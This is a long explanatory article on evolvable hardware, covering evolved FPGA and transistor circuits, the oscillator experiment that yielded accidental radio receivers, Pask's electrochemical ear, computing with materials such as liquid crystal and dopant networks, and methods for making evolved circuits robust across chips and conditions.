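
By 2021 Whitley's team had started to recreate the tone discriminator, and *Circuit Shorts*, a column in the electronics magazine *Elektor*, was urging readers to try the same with the new open-source tools. The column also raised the concern that engineers can hardly verify a circuit they do not fully understand.

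The 2022 replication, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, reached that goal by reproducing the old Xilinx chip's structure on an iCE40. Earlier attempts with the open-source tools had managed only very basic tasks. Much of the advance was in speed, with over 130 times as many reconfigurations per second as previous approaches.

Loading 250,000 candidates at 3.5 seconds each takes ten days, not counting the time the program spends playing tones. Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022), in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, describe one way to shorten loading. The iCE40 clears its configuration memory before each load, so a bitstream can leave out every row that contains only zeros. This and other cuts made the bitstream of one evolved design 73 to 80 percent smaller, depending on which software produced the bitstream. Loading time is almost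 proportional to size, and Fritzsch and colleagues calculate that an experiment with 250,000 loads would finish more than 11 hours sooner.

Whitley's *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024), an Indiana University dissertation, continues this line of research. Another group has found a way around the secret bitstreams of larger chips. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* uses a Xilinx chip whose lookup tables, the small memories that define each cell's logic function, can be rewritten without recompiling. Evolution can then change what every cell computes in an unclocked network within hours or days. In one version, the network's outputs perform the task directly. In another, the program also adjusts weights that combine the outputs into an answer.

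No new test of how an evolved iCE40 circuit performs on other chips or at other temperatures appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) cites both Thompson and Whitley but replaces evolution with a neural network, on the grounds that an evolutionary search has to be repeated in full for every new circuit and needs more computation as circuits get larger. The network is trained once to choose each gate's logic function from local information, and can then configure further circuits without a new search. The method works on truth tables, the lists of outputs that define each gate's logic, so it has no direct access to the delays and stray capacitances that tied the earlier circuits to their chips.

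## How did circuits meant to oscillate come to depend on radio signals and laboratory equipment?

The tone discriminator is hard to explain partly because nobody can attach a probe to the inside of an FPGA. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, Thompson's colleague Layzell (1998) describes a test board that avoids this problem by keeping the parts of the circuit outside the chip. Experimenters could choose the components, from single transistors to whole integrated circuits, and measure the voltage on any wire between them.

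### The evolvable motherboard

The board is a triangular grid of wires, with an electronic switch at each crossing that can join the two wires. Up to six plug-in boards hold the components, and each connects to eight of the grid's wires. About 1,500 switches are enough to make every possible set of connections, which gives some 10⁴²⁰ configurations. Each candidate circuit is again a string of bits, which a computer can use to set the switches in less than a millisecond.

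A random string might connect the two power lines and burn out a switch, since each switch can carry only about 25 milliamps. Layzell guarded against this by limiting the current. Every switch has a resistance of at least 50 ohms, and the layout puts at least two of them in the path of any short circuit. With at least 100 ohms in the path, a 2.5-volt supply can drive no more than 25 milliamps, which is just within the limit.

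The switches are analog and made of transistors, so each adds some resistance and a little capacitance to whatever it connects. Evolution made use of this in Layzell's first experiment, which aimed to produce a NOT gate, whose output is low when its input is high and vice versa. Layzell put a poor hand-designed gate with one transistor into the starting population, and its score tripled in 470 generations. The improved gate was essentially the same circuit, but it connected to the 0-volt line through several switches in parallel, which lowered the resistance of that path.

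### A gate that needed an oscilloscope

Layzell then evolved a NOT gate from random strings, using two transistors. Nothing worked for about 2,000 generations. Then a slightly useful circuit appeared, and within another 50 generations it reached a near-perfect score. The gate also behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope. But when Layzell traced its connections, none led to the 0-volt line. Without a return path for the current, the circuit should not have worked.

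The return path ran through the oscilloscope. Any measuring instrument draws a little current from what it measures, and the current through the oscilloscope's input resistance of 10 megohms (million ohms) was enough for the gate to work. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell (2002) report in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* that the circuit also worked in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a plain resistance, which confirms the explanation.

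The first NOT gate's dependence on the oscilloscope was easy to find and remove. A later run with ten transistors produced a NOT gate that worked without it. The first gate was not sensitive to which particular transistors it used, and scored almost the same when Layzell replaced the plug-in board with others.

### Why the test rewarded noise

The next task was to evolve an oscillator with a frequency of 25 kHz. Designers usually set an oscillator's timing with a resistor and a capacitor, and lower frequencies need larger values. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers generally add them outside it, at some expense. Layzell wanted to see whether evolution could reach a precise frequency without capacitors. The tone discriminator had shown that stray electrical properties could supply the timing. The components were ten bipolar transistors, a common type in which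 a small current controls a larger one.

A loop of logic gates will usually oscillate with little help, but a loop of transistors oscillates only if the voltages and currents around them fall within narrow ranges, which almost never happens by chance. In preliminary runs, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude (size) of an oscillation, and evolution could not get started. He decided to reward any output that varied, even noise. This was a reasonable first step because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds its output back to its input, and a circuit that amplifies noise already has some of its transistors working properly.

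Frequency measurements could also be wrong. Suppose a computer reads a voltage 100,000 times a second. Between readings, a 125 kHz wave completes exactly one cycle more than a 25 kHz wave does, so both produce the same list of numbers. Engineers call this error aliasing. The FPGA circuits in *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) passed their frequency test through aliasing, by producing a harmonic (a whole-number multiple) of the target frequency. Layzell avoided the error with a frequency-to-voltage converter, hardware whose output voltage is proportional to its input frequency. It gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, the middle of its range, and responded only to inputs above 10 millivolts.

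After setting the switches, the program waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle. It then took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds, covering 2 milliseconds in all, and calculated

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|) if f is above 60 Hz

fitness = a if f is 60 Hz or below

where a is the average amplitude of the output, f is its average frequency, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The constant k converts frequency to volts, as the converter does, so it equals 3 volts divided by 25 kHz. The last bracket is largest when the average frequency is exactly on target. The ratio f_min / f_max is close to 1 for a steady frequency and close to 0 for an erratic one.

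The values in the following example are illustrative and do not come from the experiment. Amplitudes and scores are in volts.

| Output | Amplitude | Range of readings (kHz) | Average (kHz) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True oscillator | 0.10 | 24.9 to 25.1 | 25.0 | 0.10 + 0.992 × 3.00 = 3.08 |
| Plain noise | 0.03 | 2 to 40 | 12.0 | 0.03 + 0.05 × 1.44 = 0.10 |
| Amplified outside signal | 0.03 | 24.0 to 25.0 | 24.5 | 0.03 + 0.96 × 2.94 = 2.85 |

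A silent circuit would score 0, so selection can favor circuits that produce noise. But the outside signal earns 93 percent of the true oscillator's score, nearly all of it for appearing steady during the 2-millisecond test. If the same signal had wandered between 10 and 40 kHz during the test, with the same average, it would have scored only 0.77.

Mains electricity in Britain alternates at 50 Hz and leaks into most sensitive circuits as hum. Layzell had guarded against this with the 60 Hz limit in the formula, which gave circuits no credit for the hum's frequency. But the formula did not exclude an outside signal at 25 kHz.

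### The circuits that became receivers

Some circuits scored highly, but the oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only about 10 to 50 millivolts in amplitude and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, and that the signals had been stable enough during the 2-millisecond test to earn good scores.

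A radio receiver needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, so that the faint voltage on the aerial doesn't drain away. The copper tracks printed on the motherboard served as the aerial. They led to a programmable switch that was open, or turned off, which an ordinary circuit diagram would show as a gap. The switch could serve as the input because its impedance (its opposition to alternating current) was at least 100 megohms.

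When someone brought a hand close to one of the many circuits that did not oscillate, its steady output voltage rose. It stayed high for as long as the person remained, and fell if the person was earthed (connected electrically to the ground). An electrometer, an instrument for measuring electric charge, responds the same way because charge on its input can hardly leak away. Bird and Layzell took this as confirmation that the circuits' inputs had very high impedance.

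The evidence that the computers were the source is less direct. The paper does not describe switching them off to see whether the output disappeared, and it says cautiously, "It seems that some circuits had amplified radio signals". The word "radio" could mislead, because a radio wave at 25 kHz is 12 kilometers long, and a circuit-board track near a computer probably picks up the computer's electric field much as a loose audio cable picks up hum. Nothing in the paper suggests that these circuits could tune in to a station or extract sound from a broadcast.

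In the *New Scientist* report *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Graham-Rowe (2002) says it is not known how the circuit "figured out" that a track would work as an aerial. Bird guesses in the same article that there was "probably one sudden key mutation". The scoring formula makes this plausible without the circuit having to figure anything out. Amplifiers already had an advantage because the test rewarded noise. If a mutation then left an amplifier's input attached to a long track and an open switch, and the strongest signal in the room was near 25 kHz, the score would jump as it does between the second and third rows of the table.

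Bird and Layzell were interested in the receiver mainly as a new sensor that nobody had specified. They knew of only one earlier device of this kind, Gordon Pask's 1958 electrochemical ear.

### The circuits that did oscillate

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with frequencies within 1 percent of the 25 kHz target and amplitudes of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell describe them as the first intrinsically evolved oscillators to reach their target frequencies. Bird and Layzell do not say how many circuits turned out to be receivers.

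The oscillators succeeded by the test's standard, but they were poor designs to copy. When Layzell replaced the transistors with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Transistors of the same type vary widely. Layzell's example is the BC109, whose current gain, the factor by which it multiplies a current, is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. Human designers make circuits that work with any gain above some minimum, which requires about four times as many external components for a simple amplifier. The evolutionary process tested every candidate on the same ten transistors, so a circuit could rely on their exact properties without lowering its score.

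The evolved NOT gate had survived a similar exchange, probably because it only has to put its output near one of two levels, which a moderate change in gain may not disturb. An oscillator has to produce one particular frequency, so any component change that alters its timing causes an error.

Layzell could not establish how the oscillators kept time. The slow oscillator that Thompson evolved in simulation had used beats, the slow rise and fall produced by combining two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, but probing one of the transistor circuits showed that it did not work this way. When Layzell simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance that the board was likely to have, they did not oscillate.

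Bird and Layzell think that the switches "almost certainly play an important role", so the part of the board meant only to connect the components probably contained some of the timing mechanism. Layzell had designed the motherboard so that any point in a circuit could be measured, but the switches are packed inside integrated circuits, 128 to a chip, and a probe can reach only the two ends of each switch.

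### A soldering iron and the order of the switches

Some of the working oscillators also stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, but unplugging the iron evidently still sent a tiny disturbance through the supply.

The oscillators did not need the iron, unlike the NOT gate, which had needed the oscilloscope. The disturbance had stopped the circuit, but when Layzell loaded the configuration onto the board again, the oscillation returned whether the iron was on or off.

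In further tests, the circuit did not oscillate when the computer set the same switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell suggest that it needed some initial condition, such as an electric charge in a particular place, that arose only when the switches closed in the original order. The circuit probably had two stable states, one oscillating and one silent. The original order would have left it oscillating, and a small jolt from the mains could have pushed it into the silent state, with nothing to bring it back. The pulse oscillator evolved by Whitley's team may have had the same weakness.

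The string of bits was therefore not a complete description of the circuit. Two boards with identical components and connections could behave differently because the connections had been made in a different order. The search could not reveal this as long as the loading program used one fixed order, and an engineer soldering a copy of the finished wiring would have had no reason to think the order mattered.

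Evolved circuits can also come to depend on faults in the equipment. Jason Lohn, who led the Evolvable Systems Group at NASA's Ames Research Center, told Salon that in some experiments researchers had accidentally powered the evolving circuits through a faulty wire. Replacing the wire often ruined many of the most promising circuits, because they had evolved with the fault present.

### How the story has changed in the telling

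Most people who know of this experiment know only about the radio. Graham-Rowe's article, published in August 2002, reports that after several thousand generations the "clear winner" was a radio. It does not mention the ten successful runs. Hackaday's *How To Evolve A Radio* (2018) says that "in the end" the algorithm produced circuits that acted as a radio. It credits a team from Duke University, although Layzell and Bird did the work at Sussex. The mistake may have arisen because a copy of their paper is on a Duke web server. Boing Boing repeats a one-line version from AI researcher Victoria Krakovna's list of similar cases, in which the algorithm is supposed to make an oscillator "but instead makes a radio". Salon's article is an exception, as it says that a few circuits did meet the specification and quotes the 30 percent shift in frequency.

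Krakovna also co-wrote *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which retells the story at much greater length. The paper collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behavior in machine learning, with the stated aim of verifying their historical accuracy. Its account of the receiver is mostly sound. It correctly identifies the aerial, the open switch and the nearby computers, and explains that the test rewarded noise and lasted only 2 milliseconds, but several other details differ from the original.

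| Subject | *AI Finds A Way* | Bird and Layzell |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To test whether evolution could repurpose hardware as nature repurposes organs | To evolve an oscillator of a precise frequency without capacitors |
| Why there were no capacitors | To force a non-obvious solution | Large ones are hard to make on a chip |
| The target | A "high-frequency oscillator" | 25 kHz, with the difficulty of timing increasing at lower frequencies |
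| The receivers | "A circuit" with a near-perfect score | "Some of the circuits", with high scores |
| The other results | Not mentioned | Ten of 20 runs reached the target |

The first two differences make the experiment look more like a deliberate test of evolution's inventiveness than it was. In the 2002 paper, Bird and Layzell use the comparison with nature to interpret the results, but they give a practical engineering reason for the oscillator task.

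Dharna and colleagues also join two passages from the paper with an ellipsis and quote them as one. The first says that the circuits amplified radio signals. The second, which begins "These results demonstrate", concludes that evolution in hardware may exploit any physical characteristic that can influence a circuit. In the original, the second passage comes a few paragraphs later, after the discussion of the oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the order of the switches. The joined quotation makes the radio seem to be the only basis for that conclusion, when Bird and Layzell had several independent cases to support it.

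An account that leaves out the working oscillators suggests that evolution failed at the task, although half of the runs succeeded. It also hides a problem that is harder to deal with than radio reception, which is that the working oscillators depended on particular transistors or on the order of the switches. An oscilloscope exposed the receivers as soon as anyone looked at their output, and a longer test would have lowered their scores. The working oscillators passed the same inspection, and their dependence appeared only when Layzell changed the transistors or the switch order.

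Like journalists and later authors, Layzell overstated a result. He wrote in his 1998 report that Thompson's tone discriminator "failed to work" in another area of the same chip, where Thompson had measured only a small loss. Bird told Salon that he saw the evolved radio as an "intuition pump", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for a vivid thought experiment that helps people think about a problem.

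## Can a lump of material be evolved to compute?

Thompson and Layzell evolved circuits from logic cells and transistors, which manufacturers make to behave in a known way. Bird and Layzell knew of only one forerunner of the evolved radio, Gordon Pask's electrochemical ear, which began as little more than electrodes in a dish of liquid.

### Pask's iron threads

Pask was a British researcher in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. In the 1950s he and his friend Stafford Beer, who worked for United Steel, were looking for a material that could organize itself into a controller. Beer first tried living things, feeding iron filings to a tank of water fleas so that electromagnets could influence the colony. But the uneaten filings eventually disrupted the colony's behavior.

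Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a solution of ferrous sulphate, an iron salt, and limited the current supplied to them. Bird and Di Paolo, in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*, describe how iron comes out of the solution at the more negative electrodes and forms threads along the paths where most current flows. A thread conducts better than the liquid, so it draws more current and in effect extends the electrode. The acidic solution also dissolves the thread, so it lasts only while it carries enough current to replace the lost iron, and most of its fine side branches disappear.

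Threads could repair themselves. When Pask and Beer cut a piece out of one, iron built up on the more negative side of the gap and dissolved from the other side, until the gap closed. The dish also had a simple memory. If Pask changed the pattern of currents and later restored it, the threads tended to regrow in their earlier arrangement, and regrew faster if that arrangement had lasted a long time.

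The experimenter trained the network by controlling its current supply. *The Natural History of Networks* (Pask, 1960) calls extra current a reward, in the sense that it gives the network "permission to develop". If a vibration slightly changes the current through one part of the network and the experimenter responds by supplying more, the extra current lets that part grow, which may strengthen its response to the next vibration. Parts that receive no current shrink. This is a kind of selection, but it happens in a single dish, without a population of candidates or a string of bits to copy.

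One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and Beer hung a microphone from an upstairs window into Baker Street in London and used the noise of the dawn traffic as a stimulus. Beer remembered Pask watching the dish and saying, "It's growing an ear." In later experiments, Pask trained a network to respond to a tone of about 50 Hz, then to distinguish it from one of about 100 Hz. He told a conference audience that training took about half a day, and that the network learned to tell two sounds apart more quickly once it could detect sound. The ear was a gap in the threads, containing fine fibers that resonated with the sound.

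Pask admitted to the same audience that he could offer only a "qualitative assertion". He gave no error rate, and Beer could not later recall exactly how they had rewarded the network. Beer's story also does not explain how the sound reached the threads. If the microphone fed an electrical signal into the dish, the microphone detected the sound and the threads only had to filter its signal. *Metasensor* (2024), a proposal for robots whose sensors evolve, calls Pask's attempts "remarkable but unique". A unique experiment with so few measurements is weak evidence for what the threads could do.

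### Electrodes on a material

In 2002 Julian Miller and Keith Downing argued that Thompson's results should apply to materials other than silicon, an idea they called evolution in materio. Harding and Miller (2005) explain in *Evolution In Materio* that engineers design electronic components to respond predictably, which may make them a poor medium for a search that benefits from unusual physics.

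The usual apparatus is a sample of material touching a set of electrodes. Some electrodes carry the input signals and at least one carries the output. The rest hold configuration voltages, which an evolutionary algorithm chooses. If x stands for the inputs and v for the configuration voltages, the output is

y = f(x, v)

where f is the response of the material, which nobody needs to know.

Not every material is suitable. In a fixed network of ordinary resistors, f is a weighted sum, y = ax + bv, so the configuration voltages can only raise or lower the output. They can change how the material responds to its input only if the effect of one voltage depends on the others. The most useful samples therefore have a strongly nonlinear response, so doubling the voltages does not double the output.

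### The liquid-crystal tone discriminator

Harding and Miller's first material was the liquid crystal in an ordinary display. Its rod-shaped molecules can move around but tend to point the same way, and an electric field can turn them. Harding, Miller and Rietman's *Evolution in Materio* describes how the experimenters took the glass panel containing the liquid crystal out of a display and laid it on a version of Layzell's evolvable motherboard. Electronic switches could connect each of the board's 64 contacts to one of eight lines. One line carried the input, one led to the recorder, one was grounded and five supplied voltages between −10 and +10 volts. The display had more than 200 connections, so many of the board's contacts touched several at once.

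Each candidate consisted of 64 numbers that set the switches and five that set the voltages, which allows about 10⁸⁵ combinations if none is excluded. The population was 40, with five mutations per candidate and no crossover. A generation took about a minute, and each run lasted at most 100 generations.

The task was a version of Thompson's, with square waves of 100 Hz and 5 kHz in bursts of a quarter of a second. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for the slow tone and above it for the fast one:

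fitness = samples on the correct side of 0.1 volts / all samples

The paper's formula swaps the two levels, but its text and the recorded response match this version. A dead circuit that always gave 0 volts would have scored about one half.

Some runs failed, and Harding and colleagues do not report how many. In the successful run they show, the output was unstable but was on the correct side of the threshold most of the time. When the experimenters reloaded a successful configuration, it no longer worked, though the behavior returned after another two or three generations of evolution. They could not tell whether the liquid crystal or another component caused this. The display may have kept some charge or molecular alignment from earlier candidates, so that a configuration worked only after certain others had been tried. Layzell's oscillators similarly depended on the order in which the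 switches closed.

In a shorter position paper with the same main title, Harding, Miller and Rietman report that a tone discriminator was easier to evolve in liquid crystal than in an FPGA. Their runs took at most 4,000 tests, compared with Thompson's 250,000, but their task was also easier. Their tones were a factor of 50 apart and the output only had to cross a threshold of 0.1 volts, whereas Thompson's tones were a factor of ten apart and his circuit had to swing between 0 and 5 volts. A resistor and a capacitor can separate tones that are a factor of 50 apart, and Harding and colleagues assume that the display was acting as a resistor-capacitor network.

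The robot controller was a harder task and used twice as many input and output connections. The liquid crystal steered a simulated robot around an enclosed space with obstacles, without hitting the walls. Harding and Miller also report a controller that navigated in real time to a destination behind an obstruction. The position paper describes the controller as relatively easy to evolve, but gives no success rate or measure of how long it kept working. The same group also evolved logic gates, but these were slow and sometimes stopped working, and the group concluded that liquid crystal was unsuited to digital logic.

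### Nanotubes, gold particles and dopant atoms

Later groups chose materials for their electrical behavior. NASCENCE, a European research project of the 2010s, used carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon that conduct electricity, scattered through an insulating polymer. The path that current takes through the nanotubes depends on the voltages around it. *Evolving Robot Controllers Using Carbon Nanotubes* (2015) describes controllers evolved in this material for a simulated robot and a real one. The robots explored their surroundings, avoided obstacles and coped with faults that the experimenters introduced.

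Vissol-Gaudin, Kotsialos and colleagues instead mixed nanotubes into liquid crystal and trained the mixture to sort data points into two classes. A voltage can move and align nanotubes in a liquid, so training can rearrange the material as well as select the voltages applied to it. In this respect the mixture is more like Pask's dish than a solid sample.

In *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic*, Bose and colleagues (2015) used a genetic algorithm to find voltages that turned the same disordered patch of gold particles into each of the basic logic gates. The particles were about 20 nanometers across and separated by insulating molecules, and electrons crossed the gaps one at a time. An electron on a particle repels the next one strongly enough to block it until the surrounding voltages change, so each particle acts as a strongly nonlinear switch.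 This works only at very low temperatures, because warmer electrons have enough energy to get past the block.

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon*, worked at higher temperatures, using boron atoms embedded in silicon. Manufacturers routinely add such atoms, called dopants, to make silicon conduct. When the atoms are sparse enough, electrical charge hops from one to another, and nearby electrodes can make each hop easier or harder. The group evolved logic gates and also filters that recognized patterns in blocks of four black or white pixels. A linear classifier, which just adds up weighted inputs, then used the filters' outputs to identify handwritten digits.

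| Material | Operating temperature | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-crystal display | Room temperature | Telling 100 Hz from 5 kHz | Correct most of the time in the run shown; other runs failed |
| Nanotubes in polymer | Room temperature | Controlling a robot | Explored and avoided obstacles, despite added faults |
| Gold nanoparticles | Below about 5 kelvins (−268 °C) | Logic gates with two inputs | All gates |
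| Boron atoms in silicon | Up to room temperature | Logic gates with two inputs | All gates |
| Boron atoms in silicon | 77 kelvins (−196 °C) | Filters for handwritten digits | Substantially more accurate than a linear classifier given the raw pixels |

The results are hard to rank because a logic gate has to handle only four input combinations, while a robot has to handle an open-ended variety of situations.

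### From blind search to training with a model

Gradient-based optimization would usually need fewer measurements than evolution, but for a disordered material nobody has the equations from which to calculate a gradient.

Ruiz Euler and colleagues (2020), in *A deep-learning approach to realizing functionality in nanoelectronic devices*, got the gradient from a surrogate model of a dopant network. They measured the device's output for many voltage combinations and trained an ordinary neural network to predict it. A neural network is a known formula, so software can calculate how its output would change with each voltage. They used these gradients to find voltages that worked in the model, then applied them to the real device. The model fits only the device it was trained on, and it goes out of date if that device drifts. Searching for voltages in the model also brings back the reality gap,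 because the program may settle on voltages for which the prediction is wrong.

Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2022), in *Deep physical neural networks trained with backpropagation*, reduce this risk by keeping the real device in the loop. A physical neural network is a series of physical systems, each of which transforms a signal and passes it to the next, with adjustable settings in place of a software network's weights. Their examples used laser pulses in a crystal, a transistor circuit and a vibrating metal plate. In their method, physics-aware training, each round has four steps:

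1. Send an input x through the real system with its current settings θ, and measure the output y.
2. Compare y with the desired output, and calculate how the error L would change if y changed slightly.
3. Use an approximate computer model, f_model, to estimate how each setting affects y.
4. Combine the two and adjust the settings by a small amount.

In symbols,

θ_new = θ − η (∂f_model/∂θ)ᵀ (∂L/∂y)

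where η is the step size and ∂L/∂y comes from the measured output. The model supplies only the direction of the adjustment. If g is the true gradient of the error and m is the model's estimate, a small step changes the real error by about −η(g · m). The error therefore falls whenever the two gradients point less than 90 degrees apart, even if the model is a poor predictor of the output itself.

Using the physical device during training matters most in a network with several layers, because in pure simulation the prediction error in each layer carries over to the next. Wright and colleagues tested this by training their optical system to recognize spoken vowels. With settings trained entirely in simulation, the real system identified about 40 percent of the vowels correctly, compared with 93 percent after physics-aware training.

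*Training of physical neural networks*, a 2025 review by Momeni and colleagues, compares this method with methods that need no model. It describes the field as still limited to small laboratory demonstrations. No training method had yet been shown to work as well on large physical networks as backpropagation, the standard way of calculating gradients layer by layer, does in software.

### Is the material doing the computing?

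In Layzell's experiments, an oscilloscope and probably the motherboard's switches played a part in the evolved circuits. The liquid-crystal experiments used the same kind of board, so the board or test equipment may have contributed to those results too.

Harding and colleagues argue that the switches did not separate the tones, because their specified capacitance of about 20 picofarads seems too small to filter such low frequencies. A resistor R and a capacitor C separate frequencies around 1/(2πRC). With the 4,700-ohm resistors that protected the display, 20 picofarads gives 1.7 megahertz, more than 300 times the frequency of the higher tone. But a larger resistance would lower that figure. If the current had to pass through 10 megohms, the input resistance of Layzell's oscilloscope, the same capacitance would give about 800 Hz, between the two tones. Harding and colleagues do not give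 the input resistance of their recorder, and they accept that more work is needed to prove that the liquid crystal is responsible.

The most direct control is to repeat the search without the material for the same number of generations, with the electrodes left bare or the sample replaced by ordinary resistors and capacitors. If the scores are just as good, the material was not needed. Testing freshly prepared samples is a useful second check, since a result that appears with only one sample may depend on an accidental feature of its wiring.

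Logic gates offer a stricter test. An XOR gate gives a high output when exactly one of its two inputs is high. In a circuit of resistors, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so

y(0,0) + y(1,1) = y(0,1) + y(1,0)

whatever the weights. XOR needs both terms on the left to be below the threshold and both on the right to be above it, which makes the equation impossible. Resistive wiring followed by a single threshold therefore cannot produce an XOR gate. The gold and boron devices both did, so something in them was nonlinear. With gold, temperature helps to identify it, because warming removes the blocking of single electrons while leaving the metal wiring almost unchanged.

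When the readout is also trained, it needs its own control. For the handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues gave the raw pixels to a linear classifier and compared its accuracy with that of the version that used the boron filters. The filters contributed only the improvement over the raw-pixel classifier.

The same question arises with the most advanced of these devices. Zolfagharinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Analogue speech recognition based on physical computing*, used dopant networks at room temperature to extract features from raw audio, much as the inner ear does. A second analog chip, which stores the weights of a neural network as electrical conductances, then identified the word. Together they were nearly as accurate as software on two standard sets of recorded speech. The dopant networks used about 300 nanojoules per word and the second chip about 78 microjoules, some 260 times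 as much. Because the second chip contained the trained classifier, the overall accuracy doesn't show how much the dopant networks contributed. Measuring their contribution requires training the same classifier on the audio without them.

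## How can an evolved circuit be made to work on other chips and in other conditions?

An evolved circuit that works on only one chip is hard to put into a product, because the manufacturer would have to repeat the search for every copy. The same is true of voltages that turn one particular patch of gold particles into a logic gate. The tone discriminator lost some performance when Thompson moved it or changed its temperature, and the oscillator that Whitley's team evolved gave no output on two of three other chips. Neither search had tested circuits under such changes.

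Engineers can test circuits on more chips and in more conditions so that fragile ones score badly, or they can keep the narrow test and repeat the search whenever conditions change.

### Testing across the operating envelope

According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson first listed the conditions that could upset the tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, the chip's packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the chip. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) then continued the search on five FPGAs held at the limits of these conditions, in a setup known as the Evolvatron. The chips came from different factories, according to *Evolvable Hardware for Autonomous Systems* (Stoica, 2005), a tutorial from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

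The search started from the final population of the original experiment. Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases, but they don't say how robust the circuits were, or whether a case is a chip or a run.

Five chips can cover only a small part of the range of operating conditions, because seven conditions with two extremes each give 128 combinations. Repeating each of the original run's 250,000 five-second tests under every combination on one chip would have taken about five years. Testing on several chips at once avoids the delay, but every extra combination needs its own chip, heater and power supply.

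Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the tone task with robustness as the main aim. Silva and Floriano (2009), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design*, a set of university lecture slides about the experiment, explain the procedure. The program kept a single circuit instead of a population. At each step it made three random changes, loaded the new circuit into four FPGAs at the same time, and undid the changes if the score fell. The score was

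score on one chip = difference between the outputs for the two tones − penalty for extra switching

fitness = lowest of the four chips' scores

The penalty was new, and it discouraged the irregular waveforms that had done well in the original run.

Thompson and Layzell also supplied a 6 MHz clock signal, which the circuit could use or ignore, and the evolved circuit used it. Silva and Floriano say that this circuit worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, but that nobody can explain exactly how it works. It is still much less mysterious than the first tone discriminator, because when Thompson and Layzell simulated it as ordinary digital logic, the simulation behaved exactly like the chip. No simulation of the first circuit had ever told the tones apart.

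The experiment did not require digital behavior. But circuits that relied on the peculiarities of one chip scored badly on the other three, and the circuit that survived could be described in standard logic. Its design was still odd, because the simulated waveforms contained many transient signals. Thompson suggested that evolution can find robust digital circuits that human designers would not consider.

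### Average score or worst score

Taking the lowest of the four scores is a strict rule, and the obvious alternative is to average them. Garvie, Flascher and colleagues (2020), in *Evolved Transistor Array Robot Controllers*, used a compromise. They ranked a candidate's scores from best to worst and gave the worst ones more weight:

F = 2 / (N(N + 1)) × (1 × f₁ + 2 × f₂ + … + N × f_N)

where N is the number of trials, f₁ is the best score and f_N the worst. With six trials, the worst counts six times as much as the best.

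The following example uses invented scores. Each of the four circuits was tested on four chips, and a perfect score is 1.

| Circuit | Scores on the four chips | Average | Worst | Rank-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.80, 0.40, 0.40, 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.28 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

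Averaging places A above B, because A's three perfect results outweigh its near-failure on the fourth chip. Using the worst score places B above A, but it doesn't separate C from D, although C partly works on three chips and D works on none. A search that uses the worst score and begins with random circuits could therefore run for a long time before any candidate scored above zero. Starting from circuits that already work, as Thompson did in 1998, makes this less likely. Rank weighting places B slightly above A and still places C above D.

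Worst-case scoring can take a lot of computing time when there are many cases to check. *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper evident analog circuits* (2010) describes a search for circuits that survive the failure of any one component. Each candidate's score was its worst performance across all the places where a fault could occur, so circuits with more components needed more tests. The researchers used surrogate models to reduce the computing time, then built some of the circuits to check that they were robust in practice.

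### Scoring in simulation and in hardware

In *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000) thought that testing candidates over the full range of operating conditions would be practical only in simple cases, especially for equipment that must qualify for space or military use. They instead proposed testing some candidates on a chip and others in a simulator. A circuit then fails in the simulator if it depends on physics that the simulator doesn't model, and fails on the chip if it depends on the simulator's errors.

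They tried this on JPL's field-programmable transistor array (FPTA), a chip whose configuration bits connect individual transistors instead of logic cells. The task was to evolve an AND gate, whose output is high only when both inputs are high, from a single cell with eight transistors and 24 switches. Each run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations.

Stoica and colleagues did about 20 runs using only the simulator. Of the two best circuits they examined, the one with the higher score failed on the chip and the other worked. They did another 20 or so runs using only the chip, and the winning circuit they describe failed in the simulator.

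Stoica and colleagues then made five runs with each of two mixed methods. In the combined method, every candidate was tested on both the chip and the simulator and received the average score. In the complementary method, each candidate was tested on only one of them, chosen with equal probability. A fragile circuit could score well once under the complementary method if it got the test it could pass, but its descendants would eventually get the other test and fail. With both methods, the best six circuits of the last generation behaved similarly on the chip and in the simulator.

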